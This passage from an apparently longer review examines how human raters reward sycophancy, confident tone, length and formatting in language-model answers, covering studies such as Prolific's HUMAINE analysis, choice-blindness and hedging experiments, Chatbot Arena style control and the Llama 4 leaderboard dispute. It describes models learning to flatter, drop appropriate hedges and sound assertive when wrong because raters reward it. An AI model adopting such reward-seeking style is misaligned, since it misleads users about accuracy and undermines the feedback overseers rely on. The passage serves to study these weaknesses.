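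The table gives odds ratios for a difference of one standard deviation between the two answers. Sycophancy here means agreement or praise that the facts don't support, and substance means how far the model achieved the user's goal. The last two columns are calculated from the odds ratios.

| Feature | Pooled odds ratio | Within-model odds ratio | Share of pooled effect remaining (log scale) | Within-model chance of winning |
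|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 | 40% | 52.8% |
| Substance | 1.49 | 1.28 | 62% | 56.1% |
| Length | 0.94 | 0.96 | 66% | 49.0% |

If two answers are otherwise equally likely to win, an odds ratio of 1.12 gives the more sycophantic one a 52.8% chance (1.12 / 2.12). The pooled ratio would raise that to 57.1%. At a ratio of 1.12, a 73% preference like the one in the ibuprofen example would require a difference of almost nine standard deviations. The effect on any one vote is therefore small, but a reward model trained on many thousands of votes can still learn it.

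Odds ratios multiply, so their logarithms are the right scale for dividing an effect into parts. Controlling for the strength of the models in the regression lowers the odds ratio from 1.33 to 1.12. Its logarithm falls from 0.285 to 0.113, which removes 60% of the effect and leaves 40%.

Prolific calls this 60% an artefact and attributes it to "weak models that happen to be sycophantic". The arithmetic is right, but the explanation is backwards. Weak models lose more often, so if they were the sycophantic ones, pooling would have pushed the ratio below 1.12. Pooling raised it to 1.33, so the more sycophantic models must have tended to be stronger. That is hard to reconcile with Prolific's remark that models relying on flattery rank near the bottom. Some of the 60% may also be a real reward for models that flatter in every conversation, since the strength term would absorb that reward.

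Prolific also counted two kinds of win. In a "taste win", the answer with more substance wins without being longer or more flattering. In a "cheap win", the answer with less substance wins while being longer or more flattering. Taste wins outnumbered cheap wins by 2.49 to 1 (95% interval 2.39 to 2.60), though most votes were neither. In mid-2025 the two were about ten percentage points apart, which at that ratio makes them roughly 17% and 7% of votes. By 2026 the gap had narrowed to about six points and cheap wins had risen towards 9% of votes, so the recent ratio may be nearer 1.7 to 1. Prolific attributes this to newer models being closer in substance, which leaves more votes to be decided on surface features.

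Neither the ratio nor the odds ratios show that raters prefer true answers, because a language model scored the features without checked labels. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes the method for an earlier edition with 28 models. GPT-4.1 read each transcript and rated goal achievement from 1 to 5, giving a 4 if the model clearly did what the user asked. In that edition 92.6% of conversations received a 4 or 5, so the score did little to separate good answers from bad ones. Health and medicine was the most common subject, at 12.9% of conversations, and the wrong answer about ibuprofen could easily get a 4 if the user thanked the model and left.

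The "substance" that raters reward may therefore include some of the same fluent, complete-looking text that misleads them. Prolific also has a commercial interest in the finding, because it sells access to the people who give such ratings. It keeps the conversations private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from rescoring them. However, it reports several results that are unfavorable to its product, including the reward for sycophancy and a failure to predict individual votes.

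Prolific's predictors used the conversation to identify the preferred answer with about 66% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Using a language model that read both answers side by side changed accuracy by about one percentage point. Another model studied past choices and proposed new features, but scoring answers on those features without knowing which had won lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Part of the difficulty comes from HUMAINE's pairing algorithm, which, according to Petrova and colleagues, favours match-ups whose outcome is most uncertain. A predictor might do better on pairs drawn at random.

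A single factor also accounts for 65% of the variance in the five ratings that each participant gives, so the separate ratings mostly reflect one overall impression. The closeness of this figure to the 66% ceiling is no evidence that 66% is a natural limit, though Prolific suggests that the two match for a reason. A share of variance and a rate of correct predictions are different quantities, and a predictor that explained no variance would still be right about half the time.

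The factor matters for anyone designing a rating form, because a question about accuracy may only record the overall impression a second time. In a pilot study with 514 people, Petrova and colleagues could not statistically separate ratings of task effectiveness from ratings of reasoning. In their main study, participants declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety in 65% of comparisons, but an overall tie in only 10%. Many people evidently chose a winner without seeing a difference in how far they could trust the two models.

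### Whether raters would choose the same answer again

The votes that Prolific couldn't predict may depend on something its features miss, or the same people might vote differently on another day. Only repeating the comparisons can distinguish these explanations, and Prolific has not yet done so.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* includes a small test of this kind, in which ten participants returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of them (68%). Agreement was 73.9% when they had first rated an answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had rated it "slightly better".

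This puts a limit on how well anyone could predict a single choice. If a person leans towards one answer in every pair with probability q, they repeat their choice with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

which is 68% when q is 80%. A perfect predictor would then be right 80% of the time. But a person who is certain about 36% of pairs and tosses a coin for the rest also repeats 68% of their choices, and in that case the best predictor is right only 68% of the time. Other mixtures fall between the two. Prolific's 66% is close to the lower figure, so inconsistency could explain much of its ceiling. Ten people judging personalised answers are thin evidence about HUMAINE, though, and the calculation treats every failure to repeat a choice as a reversal.

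People are more consistent on some tasks than on others. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they later saw a pair again in the opposite order, no rating changed by more than one point. It may be easier to judge how similar two answers are than which one is better.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested raters for choice blindness, the failure to notice that something presented as one's own choice is not what one chose. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of responses from a public RLHF dataset. After some comparisons, a new page showed them a response labeled as their choice and asked them to justify it. Four times per person, the page showed the response they had rejected. Participants failed to object in 91% of the 200 swaps (95% interval, 86.2% to 94.2%), and 39 of the 50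 never objected. The interval is somewhat too narrow because it treats each person's four swaps as independent.

One participant had chosen a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When that explanation was replaced with a response claiming that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised the replacement as specific and accurate.

The experiment doesn't show that these participants had no real preference. The page showed only one response, without an A or B label, so they had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked, whereas many rating interfaces keep both in view. The swap also came after the choice, so it can't show that anyone would have chosen differently the next time. In 69 of the 200 cases, the justification described the response the person had originally chosen, which suggests that they retained some of their first judgement. Language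 models classified the justifications, with some manual checking.

A better reason to distrust written justifications is that, in 42 cases in the experiment, people explained their choice by citing features of the response they had rejected. Asking raters for reasons to learn which cues they used may therefore produce explanations they made up afterwards.

Wu also found that unreliable labels only slightly lower a reward model's accuracy at predicting ratings it hasn't seen, a measure developers often use to check these models. Swapping 10% of the training labels at random lowered this accuracy by 0.9 percentage points in the smaller of two reward models, and swapping 30% lowered it by 4.5 points.

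Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some ratings don't record a preference. They draw on survey research from the 1960s, in which people often gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. They also cite a rater in the PRISM dataset who scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

Their wider count for PRISM is less reliable. They report that the same rater's scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 near-duplicate pairs (20%), but only 65 of those 136 pairs contained the same response. Most of the others paired different answers to the same question, which a careful rater could have good reason to score differently.

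For the effect on majority verdicts, they turned to a dataset of harm ratings. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, had 100 people rate 150 prompts from 0 for benign to 100 for the greatest potential harm. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts by theme and calculated for each rater

inconsistency = variance of scores within a theme / variance expected in a random group of prompts

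They then repeatedly drew five raters, took a majority verdict on whether each prompt scored above 50, and compared the results for all raters with those for the more consistent half. Their headline finding is that filtering out inconsistent raters flips 18.6% of majority labels, but in the detailed results, using only the more consistent raters flipped 17 of the 150 labels, or 11.3%. Using only the less consistent raters flipped 11, and the headline figure matches the two counts added together.

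Even 11.3% is hard to interpret, because Li and colleagues chose borderline prompts. They aimed to have 84% of them in the middle of the harm range, where a slightly different panel can easily change the majority. Removing half the raters at random would also flip some labels, so the filter would have to flip more than that to show an effect.

The measure of inconsistency is also questionable because it never compares two ratings of the same prompt. Someone who scores mild prompts low and severe ones high within a theme will look less consistent than someone who scores them all at 90. This could help explain why the more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret that difference as a sign that unstable raters are more permissive, but there is no checked label to show which half was right. The researchers leave open whether filtering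 would improve a reward model.

It is hard to screen out inconsistent raters in advance. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency that Ghafouri and colleagues measured, and Prolific found that demographics explain about 1% of how people judge. But individuals do seem to have habits. In about 42% of HUMAINE votes, the rater favoured the overall winner on nearly all the dimensions, and in 17% the rater favoured the loser on at least one. People who had shown one of these patterns were on average 2.7 times as likely as chance to repeat it.

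Repeating some items is therefore the practical way to measure stability. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, in a later session or at least 20 items apart. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They advise at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, but with 20 repeats, a single rater's agreement rate of 70% still has a margin of error of about 20 points. Pooling the repeats from many raters gives a much more precise figure for the whole dataset. Swapping the order of the two answers the second time also shows whether raters favour a position.

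Stable ratings can still be wrong. A rater who always chooses the assertive answer will pass all of these consistency tests, and removing less consistent raters would give that rater's habit more weight. Drawing the repeated pairs from those with checked labels lets the same judgements measure both consistency and accuracy.

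## Confident tone

People often have good reason to trust a confident speaker. Suppose two friends are choosing a restaurant, and one has heard from her sister that the Thai place is much better. She will probably argue for it more firmly than her friend, who is only guessing, and he does well to give way even if she never mentions her sister. Thomas and McFadyen described this pattern in 1995 and named it the confidence heuristic. As Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, the heuristic is that speakers express more confidence when they have stronger information, and listeners find confident claims more persuasive. Thomas and McFadyen showed mathematically that when people have common interests, unlike a customer and a used-car dealer, behaving this way lets them exchange information efficiently and reach the best joint decision.

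### When confidence reflects knowledge

Pulford and colleagues tested the heuristic with pairs of students who earned money for agreeing on the right answer. In the first experiment, 28 pairs tried to match a police-style composite picture to one of nine photographs. In the key trials, one partner had a good likeness and the other a poor one. Neither could see the other's picture, and they had two minutes to talk. Students with the poor likeness chose the right face 60% of the time after talking to their partner, compared with 7% for students in a pilot study who worked alone from the poor likenesses. The better-informed partners chose correctly 66% of the time, slightly less often than students who worked alone from the good likenesses (73%).

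A simpler task, matching shapes by size, produced a much larger effect. The partner with strong evidence prevailed in 86% of trials, and the partner with weak evidence in 8%. A third experiment found similar effects in face-to-face conversation and instant messaging, which suggests that words alone can convey confidence. However, these experiments varied the evidence rather than the tone, and partners could describe what they saw, so some of the persuasion probably came from the descriptions.

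People may also favour a speaker who is too confident. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, meaning that stocks given a 70% chance of rising did so about 70% of the time. The other was overconfident. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. The advisers' confidence affected how knowledgeable they seemed and, in the third experiment, how many correct judgements students thought the advisers had made.

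Listeners can correct for overconfidence if they learn about a speaker's mistakes. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Tenney and colleagues asked people to judge two witnesses to a car accident. According to the British Psychological Society, participants at first found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had made a mistake about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the unconfident witness more credible. In two further experiments, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found that neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom participants believed. The researchers concluded that people treat confidence as a valid cue until they get evidence of how well it matches a speaker's accuracy.

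A confident tone is therefore most reliable as a cue when speakers' confidence depends on what they know and when listeners find out about errors. A rater who accepts the wrong answer about ibuprofen usually moves on to the next item without learning of the mistake.

People can be slow to recover from an overconfident source, even with feedback after every answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) ran a 50-round trivia game in which players chose each round whether to rely on an AI agent's answer or look it up. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer and lost one for relying on a wrong answer. The agent's wording could be emphatic ("I'm sure it's") or hedged ("I'm not certain, but maybe").

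One group of players saw emphatic wording only with right answers and hedges only with wrong ones. They made the right decision 97% of the time. For a second group, five of the first 20 answers were wrong but emphatic. These players were right 76% of the time in the rounds with misleading wording and 86% in the later rounds, when the wording was reliable again. A third group saw five right answers with hedges and recovered to 98%. The researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants as possible spammers, so typical players may do worse than these figures suggest.

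### Errors that raters miss in assertive answers

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking and colleagues tested how tone affects raters' ability to find errors. They used older models, such as Falcon 40B and Llama 2 13B, to write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides.

In their first study, one group of crowdworkers checked 900 outputs for ten kinds of error, and another group scored the outputs' overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, while factual errors and inconsistencies with the request lowered it much less. This may be partly because crowdworkers also supplied the error labels, so any factual errors they missed would have weakened the measured relationship between factual errors and quality scores.

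The researchers also included distractors, pairs in which the model had written one answer for a different prompt. Crowdworkers scored the mismatched answer lower over 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. But they also marked it as factually wrong or self-contradictory more often, although an answer to the wrong question can still be true and consistent. Their instructions told them to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. A general dislike of the answer seems to have influenced their more specific judgements, as with Prolific's participants, whose separate ratings mostly reflected one overall impression.

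The main experiment varied the models' style with hidden instructions to answer in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way", to be authoritative, assertive and persuasive, to use simple language, or to use complex language. Separate groups of crowdworkers marked errors, scored quality and rated the style of 1,500 outputs.

An instruction can change how many errors a model makes as well as how it sounds, so the researchers themselves labelled 300 examples for each kind of error. They acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased but treat them as a useful estimate of the true error rates. The table gives the percentage of outputs that each group marked as containing an error, excluding refusals.

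| Instruction | Factual error: crowd | Factual error: researchers | Inconsistent with request: crowd | Inconsistent with request: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |

The crowd and the researchers ranked the instructions in opposite orders. According to the researchers' labels, cautious answers contained factual errors least often and assertive answers most often. A developer who used the crowd's labels to choose the most accurate style would therefore have chosen the assertive one.

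If the researchers' sample was representative, crowdworkers caught at most 57% of the cautious answers with factual errors (7.1 / 12.5), 21% of those written without a style instruction and 9% of the assertive ones. The false positive rate was therefore at least 43%, 79% and 91% respectively. These are lower limits because some of the answers they marked may have been correct.

The estimates are rough because the 300 examples were spread over five conditions. With only about 60 examples in each, the researchers' percentages each have a margin of error of around ten points. For factual errors, the gap between the crowd and the researchers was 22 points for assertive answers and 5 for cautious ones, which is probably too large a difference to be chance. The gap for answers without a style instruction was 16 points, too close to the assertive figure to show that the assertive instruction made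 detection worse than usual.

Lack of time may explain some of the missed errors. Crowdworkers were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they were paid 60p per pair. At the median rate of over £13 an hour, that is less than three minutes to check two answers for seven kinds of error. But crowdworkers also missed many inconsistencies with the request, which they could find just by comparing two texts on the screen. The researchers found repetition in 10.5% of the assertive answers, while crowdworkers found it in 1.2%.

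The cautious instruction also made the models less useful, raising the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Excluding refusals may make the remaining cautious answers look more accurate, because the models may have refused some prompts they would have got wrong. The researchers say that including refusals doesn't significantly change their conclusions. They also observed that cautious answers tended to be shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

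It is less clear why crowdworkers marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in the others. The hedges may have prompted them to check more carefully and find real errors, or led them to mark correct answers as wrong. The overall rates cannot distinguish between these explanations, but comparing the two groups' labels answer by answer would help.

Language complexity had little effect on crowdworkers' judgements. They marked factual errors in 5.1% of answers in simple language and 4.4% of those in complex language, while the researchers found errors in 25.0% and 18.6%, respectively.

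Ratings of assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with quality scores, but this probably overstates how much raters reward a firm tone. The form asked how "assertive and persuasive" each response was, and a better answer is likely to be more persuasive. The hidden instructions also made tone vary more than it normally would, which tends to increase a correlation. The average quality scores are easier to interpret. The assertive instruction raised them only slightly, while cautious answers scored lowest.

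### A penalty on hedges

Zhou and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in the data that developers use for training. They examined four comparison datasets used to train an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project, including data from OpenAI and Anthropic. Emphatic wording appeared in 2.72% of the texts raters chose and 2.95% of those they rejected, which suggests that raters did not favor it. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of chosen texts and 5.02% of rejected ones.

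The researchers also compared hedged and emphatic wording with plain statements, which express neither certainty nor doubt. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. They chose plain texts 9% more often than emphatic ones.

Penalizing hedges would teach a model something different from rewarding confidence. If raters liked emphasis, training on their choices would encourage phrases such as "I'm certain", which a developer could easily search for. A penalty on hedges encourages a model to leave out "probably" or "I think", which produces a plain statement with no telltale phrase, like the wrong answer about ibuprofen ("The two drugs act independently").

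Readers nevertheless treat plain statements as confident. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people trivia questions with only the opening words of an AI agent's answer. Participants chose to rely on the agent nearly 90% of the time after an emphatic opening, and about as often after a plain one such as "The answer is". After a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

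A test of how much raters rely on tone should include a plain version of each answer as well as a hedged and an emphatic one. If a researcher compares only the hedged and emphatic versions, a difference in approval could come from raters penalizing hedges, favoring emphasis, or both.

The reward model also scored plain wording highest. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, with the kinds of opening they had shown to people. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 5.89-point difference between plain and hedged openings would give the plain one a win probability of over 99%, a far stronger preference than raters showed in the datasets. The test may exaggerate the effect of wording, however, because wording matters less when a reward model has a full answer to score.

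Zhou and colleagues describe raters as biased against uncertainty, but the datasets lack checked labels, so they cannot show that raters were wrong to reject the hedged texts. Hedges can be a valid sign of error. When the researchers asked nine models 284 multiple-choice questions, using a range of prompts, 53% of the emphatic answers were correct, compared with 32% of the hedged ones. Preferring the emphatic answers would have given a rater some gain in accuracy, though almost half of those answers were wrong. Penalizing hedges does more harm when a hedge is appropriate, as in the correct answer about ibuprofen.

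### What readers can tell from an answer

Language models often contain more information about whether their answers are right than readers can get from the answers. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured this difference in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. For multiple-choice questions, they measured the model's confidence as the probability it assigned to its chosen option. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true". Participants saw the question and the model's explanation, but not these probabilities, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct.

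The researchers compared the two sets of estimates using the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer receives a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

| Model | Questions | AUC from model's probabilities | AUC from readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
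| GPT-4o mini | Trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, even though the models' probabilities contained useful information.

On the multiple-choice questions, participants also overestimated how often the models were right. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered only 55% and 50% correctly. Participants had no obvious way of knowing that the questions were unusually hard for the models. This could explain some of the overestimation but not the low AUC, which depends only on how participants ranked the answers.

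Participants had little knowledge of their own to rely on. When they answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time.

In a second experiment, 179 people read explanations that varied in tone and length. The researchers told the models to express low, medium or high confidence, regardless of how likely the answer was to be correct. Tone was therefore almost useless as a cue, but participants still relied on it. They gave the lowest estimates to answers that began "I am not sure" and the highest to those that began "I am sure".

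Longer explanations also increased participants' confidence without helping them judge correctness. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words, while the shortest responses used about nine words to give only the answer and a statement of confidence. Across the three models, the AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest responses, a difference that could be due to chance.

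Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a model's tone matched its probabilities. They kept only the cases where tone and probability already matched, such as "I am not sure" with a low probability. In these cases, participants' estimates were closer to the model's true accuracy than estimates based on the original explanations, and they separated right answers from wrong ones better.

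This was a simulation using existing responses, and no participant read a series of answers with consistently reliable wording. The real benefit might be larger, since players in Zhou and colleagues' game learned to use reliable wording almost perfectly after about 20 rounds. It might be smaller in ordinary use, where people seldom get feedback as quickly as those players did.

### Differences between languages

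The reading experiments by Hosking, Zhou and Steyvers and their colleagues were all in English. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, 2025) recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 trivia questions in English and 30 in the other language. As in the earlier study, they saw only the opening of an AI agent's answer and decided whether to rely on it.

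The researchers combined the results with a separate test of how often models were wrong when they used emphatic wording. The table shows their figures for GPT-4o. The last row is the product of the first two, which estimates how often an emphatic answer would be both wrong and relied on.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on emphatic wording | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
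| GPT-4o was wrong when emphatic | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Estimated overreliance | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

The multiplication assumes that people rely on wrong emphatic answers as often as on right ones. It also combines reliance figures from geography trivia with error rates from multiple-choice exams. People who can read the whole answer, or who know the subject, might reject more of the wrong answers.

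The error rates also depend heavily on the model. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, was wrong in 38% of its emphatic answers in English and 77% in German. Neither of the two Llama models in the study was noticeably more accurate when emphatic than when hedging, so their tone had almost no validity as a cue. These models and GPT-4o date from 2024, and current models may be wrong less often when they sound certain. Under the checklist for judging a cue, errors are counted again whenever the model changes, and these results are a reason to count them separately for each language too.

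Hedges can also have different effects in different languages. Japanese speakers use them more often in ordinary conversation, and GPT-4o followed this pattern. When Rathi and colleagues prompted it to express its certainty, 59% of its expressions in Japanese were hedges, compared with about 4% in English. But the bilingual participants were also more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese. The researchers conclude that this cancels out the protection that more frequent hedging might provide.

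Their estimates don't fully support that conclusion, because they leave out how often a model is emphatic. In English, 42% of GPT-4o's expressions were emphatic, so people would rely on a wrong emphatic answer about 3.1% of the time (0.42 × 7.5%). In Japanese, at most 41% could have been emphatic, which gives an upper limit of 4.8%, so the true figure could be higher or lower than in English. A full comparison would also have to count wrong hedged answers that people relied on.

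A hedge translated into another language may not affect raters in the same way. Anyone comparing models across languages should therefore measure how much raters rely on hedged, plain and emphatic wording in each language.

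## Fluency, length and formatting

Raters respond to how an answer reads and looks as well as to how confident it sounds. Ease of reading, which psychologists call processing fluency, affects judgements of truth. In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were moderately or highly visible against a white background. Participants judged the moderately visible statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the highly visible ones significantly more often, although colour was unrelated to whether a statement was true.

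### When easy reading is a sign of truth

Reber and Christian Unkelbach argued in 2010 that relying on fluency can still be a sound inference. Repetition makes a statement easier to process, so a statement that reads easily is often one the reader has met before. If most of the statements people meet are true, the familiar ones are a good bet. The argument uses Bayes' theorem:

P(true | fluent) = P(fluent | true) × P(true) / [P(fluent | true) × P(true) + P(fluent | false) × P(false)]

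Suppose a quiz has equal numbers of true and false statements, and a reader has already seen 40% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. If only the statements the reader has seen are fluent, or easy to read, then a fluent statement has an 80% chance of being true. Judging truth by fluency works here because true statements are four times as likely as false ones to be fluent.

A language model can write a smooth sentence about a claim that nobody has made before, so how easily its prose reads depends little on what the reader has seen before. If its right and wrong answers read equally well, a fluent answer is no more likely to be true than any other answer from the model, and fluency doesn't help a rater tell them apart.

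Right and wrong answers may read slightly differently. A muddled answer can contradict itself, which makes it harder to follow. Familiar claims are also easier to take in, whoever writes them, so Reber and Unkelbach's argument still partly holds for common knowledge. It is weakest for specialist questions, where the rater has seen neither the right claim nor the wrong one before. Hosking and colleagues found that answers in simple language contained, if anything, more factual errors than answers in complex language.

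### What a longer answer may contain

A rater can see at a glance that one answer is twice as long as another. Adding a sentence on how far apart to take the two drugs, or one on how much heart health matters, would make the correct answer about ibuprofen look more thorough, but only the first would help the user.

Adding useful claims to an answer can still make it more likely to contain an error. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being right, an answer with three claims has an 86% chance of being entirely right, and one with twelve has a 54% chance. Length can therefore be a valid cue to completeness but mislead raters about accuracy in the same set of answers.

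Most of the evidence on length comes from websites where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The best known is Chatbot Arena. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares the effect of length on four such platforms, using the coefficient on the difference in length between the two answers in a Bradley-Terry regression.

| Platform | What voters compare | Length coefficient | Odds ratio | Longer answer's chance of winning |
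|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | General chat | 0.25 | 1.28 | 56.2% |
| Vision Arena | Answers about images | 0.27 | 1.31 | 56.7% |
| Search Arena | Answers based on web searches | 0.33 | 1.39 | 58.2% |
| SciArena | Answers based on scientific papers | 0.141 | 1.15 | 53.5% |

The last two columns follow from the coefficients if the models are equally strong and the answers differ by one unit of length. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the research group behind Chatbot Arena defines that unit in relative terms:

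(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

LMSYS measures length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 on this scale, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. LMSYS then normalises the result without saying how. The usual method is to divide by the standard deviation, so a coefficient of 0.25 is probably the effect of a one-standard-deviation difference in relative length.

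The low figure for SciArena can't establish that its voters are less biased towards length or that its data are more reliable, although Zhao and colleagues draw both conclusions from it. SciArena's voters are researchers, but its questions and models also differ from those on the other sites. Zhao and colleagues also asked the models for plain text and used another model to make the formatting consistent, which removes some of what makes a long answer look organised.

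The unit, one standard deviation, may also differ in size between platforms. If SciArena's answers varied in length only 56% as much as Chatbot Arena's, a standard deviation would be a smaller difference on SciArena, and its coefficient would be 0.14 even if voters everywhere reacted identically to a given relative difference in length.

A positive coefficient isn't in itself evidence of bias, because voters may prefer longer answers for containing more of what they asked for. None of the four regressions includes a checked label.

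### Ranking models as if they wrote alike

LMSYS estimated the effect of length because it wanted to remove it. Its method, style control, adds terms for presentation to the formula that ranks the models:

log-odds(A beats B) = strength of A − strength of B + the sum of (style coefficient × difference in that style feature)

The first version of LMSYS's regression included length and the numbers of headers, bold elements and lists. It is much the same regression as the within-model analysis of Prolific's votes, but Prolific wanted the coefficient on each feature, whereas LMSYS wanted the models' strengths after controlling for style.

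The changes were large for some models. The table shows selected ranks from August 2024, when several models could share a rank.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

In LMSYS's regression, length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. LMSYS calls the formatting effects second order. But controlling for formatting alone moved Claude 3 Opus up eight places, while controlling for length alone moved it up two. One reason is that longer responses tend to have more formatting. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, so controlling for formatting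 alone also removes part of the effect of length.

Scale AI, a company that sells training data, found similar effects on its own platform, where people compare answers in the middle of an ordinary conversation. According to its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer won 67% of comparisons when it was 2,000 tokens longer than its rival and 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. These are raw win rates, so they include any advantage that wordier models had for other reasons. Controlling for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth. Users also tended to favour answers that took longer to load. The company suggests they associated the wait with more careful thought, but acknowledges that an unmeasured factor could explain the pattern.

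Style control makes a ranking less dependent on presentation, but it can also remove credit for better content. LMSYS gives the example of a step-by-step explanation of a reasoning problem, which makes an answer both longer and better. The regression would attribute some of that improvement to length and lower the model's estimated strength. The method also applies one length coefficient to every question, although users probably want less text when they ask for a capital city than when they ask for a revision plan. LMSYS describes the analysis as observational and says it wants to run randomised trials.

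### The Llama 4 dispute

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download, but it had entered a different version in Chatbot Arena. Meta disclosed this in fine print, calling the entry an "experimental chat version" that was "optimized for conversationality", according to a copy of The Verge's report in the AI Incident Database.

The operators of Chatbot Arena, by then known as LMArena, said in a statement reproduced by Simon Willison (2025) that Meta should have made clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They added that Meta's reading of the rules was not what they expected from developers. They published more than 2,000 of the votes, along with the answers being judged, added the public version of the model to the site and promised to revise their policies. Meta's spokesperson replied that the company experiments with "all types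 of custom variants". Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules didn't specifically forbid customised versions.

The public version did much worse. The newsletter AiNews reported that it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Meta didn't disclose all the differences between the two versions, so the gap can't be attributed to presentation alone.

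However, some of the experimental version's success was associated with its style. When Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji count and emotional tone to style control in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, the experimental version dropped in rank. A language model classified each answer's tone, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of direct comparisons, but the coefficient for a very positive tone was only 0.03 after accounting for the models' strengths and the other style features. The coefficient for length was 0.24, almost the same as in 2024, and the one for emojis was close to zero. Much of the raw advantage of very positive answers may therefore have come from other qualities of the models that wrote them.

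A wider argument followed about developers who test several unreleased variants on the site and publish only the best. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena estimated that choosing the luckiest of 50 variants would raise a model's score by about 11 points after 3,000 votes, giving it a 51.6% chance of beating an equally good model. LMArena said that fresh votes would remove this advantage and that any larger gain must come from real improvements to the model.

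That conclusion treats being preferred as being better. Fresh votes correct for luck, but not for a style that voters reliably like. LMArena openly said that if testing helps models match people's preferences, "that's a positive thing", as The Decoder reported. This is reasonable for a site that measures which answers people prefer, but its rules don't address the problem this creates for someone who reads the ranking as a measure of accuracy.

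The rules have since become stricter. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the renamed site's policy as of April 2026, requires developers who offer a model there before its general release to confirm in writing that they will release the same model. They may still tune the model to please voters if they release the version voters saw.

### Reward models and the people they imitate

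On the platforms, people respond to many features at once. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) changed one feature at a time and compared people's choices with those of reward models. They tested length, structure (such as lists), technical jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 questions for each.

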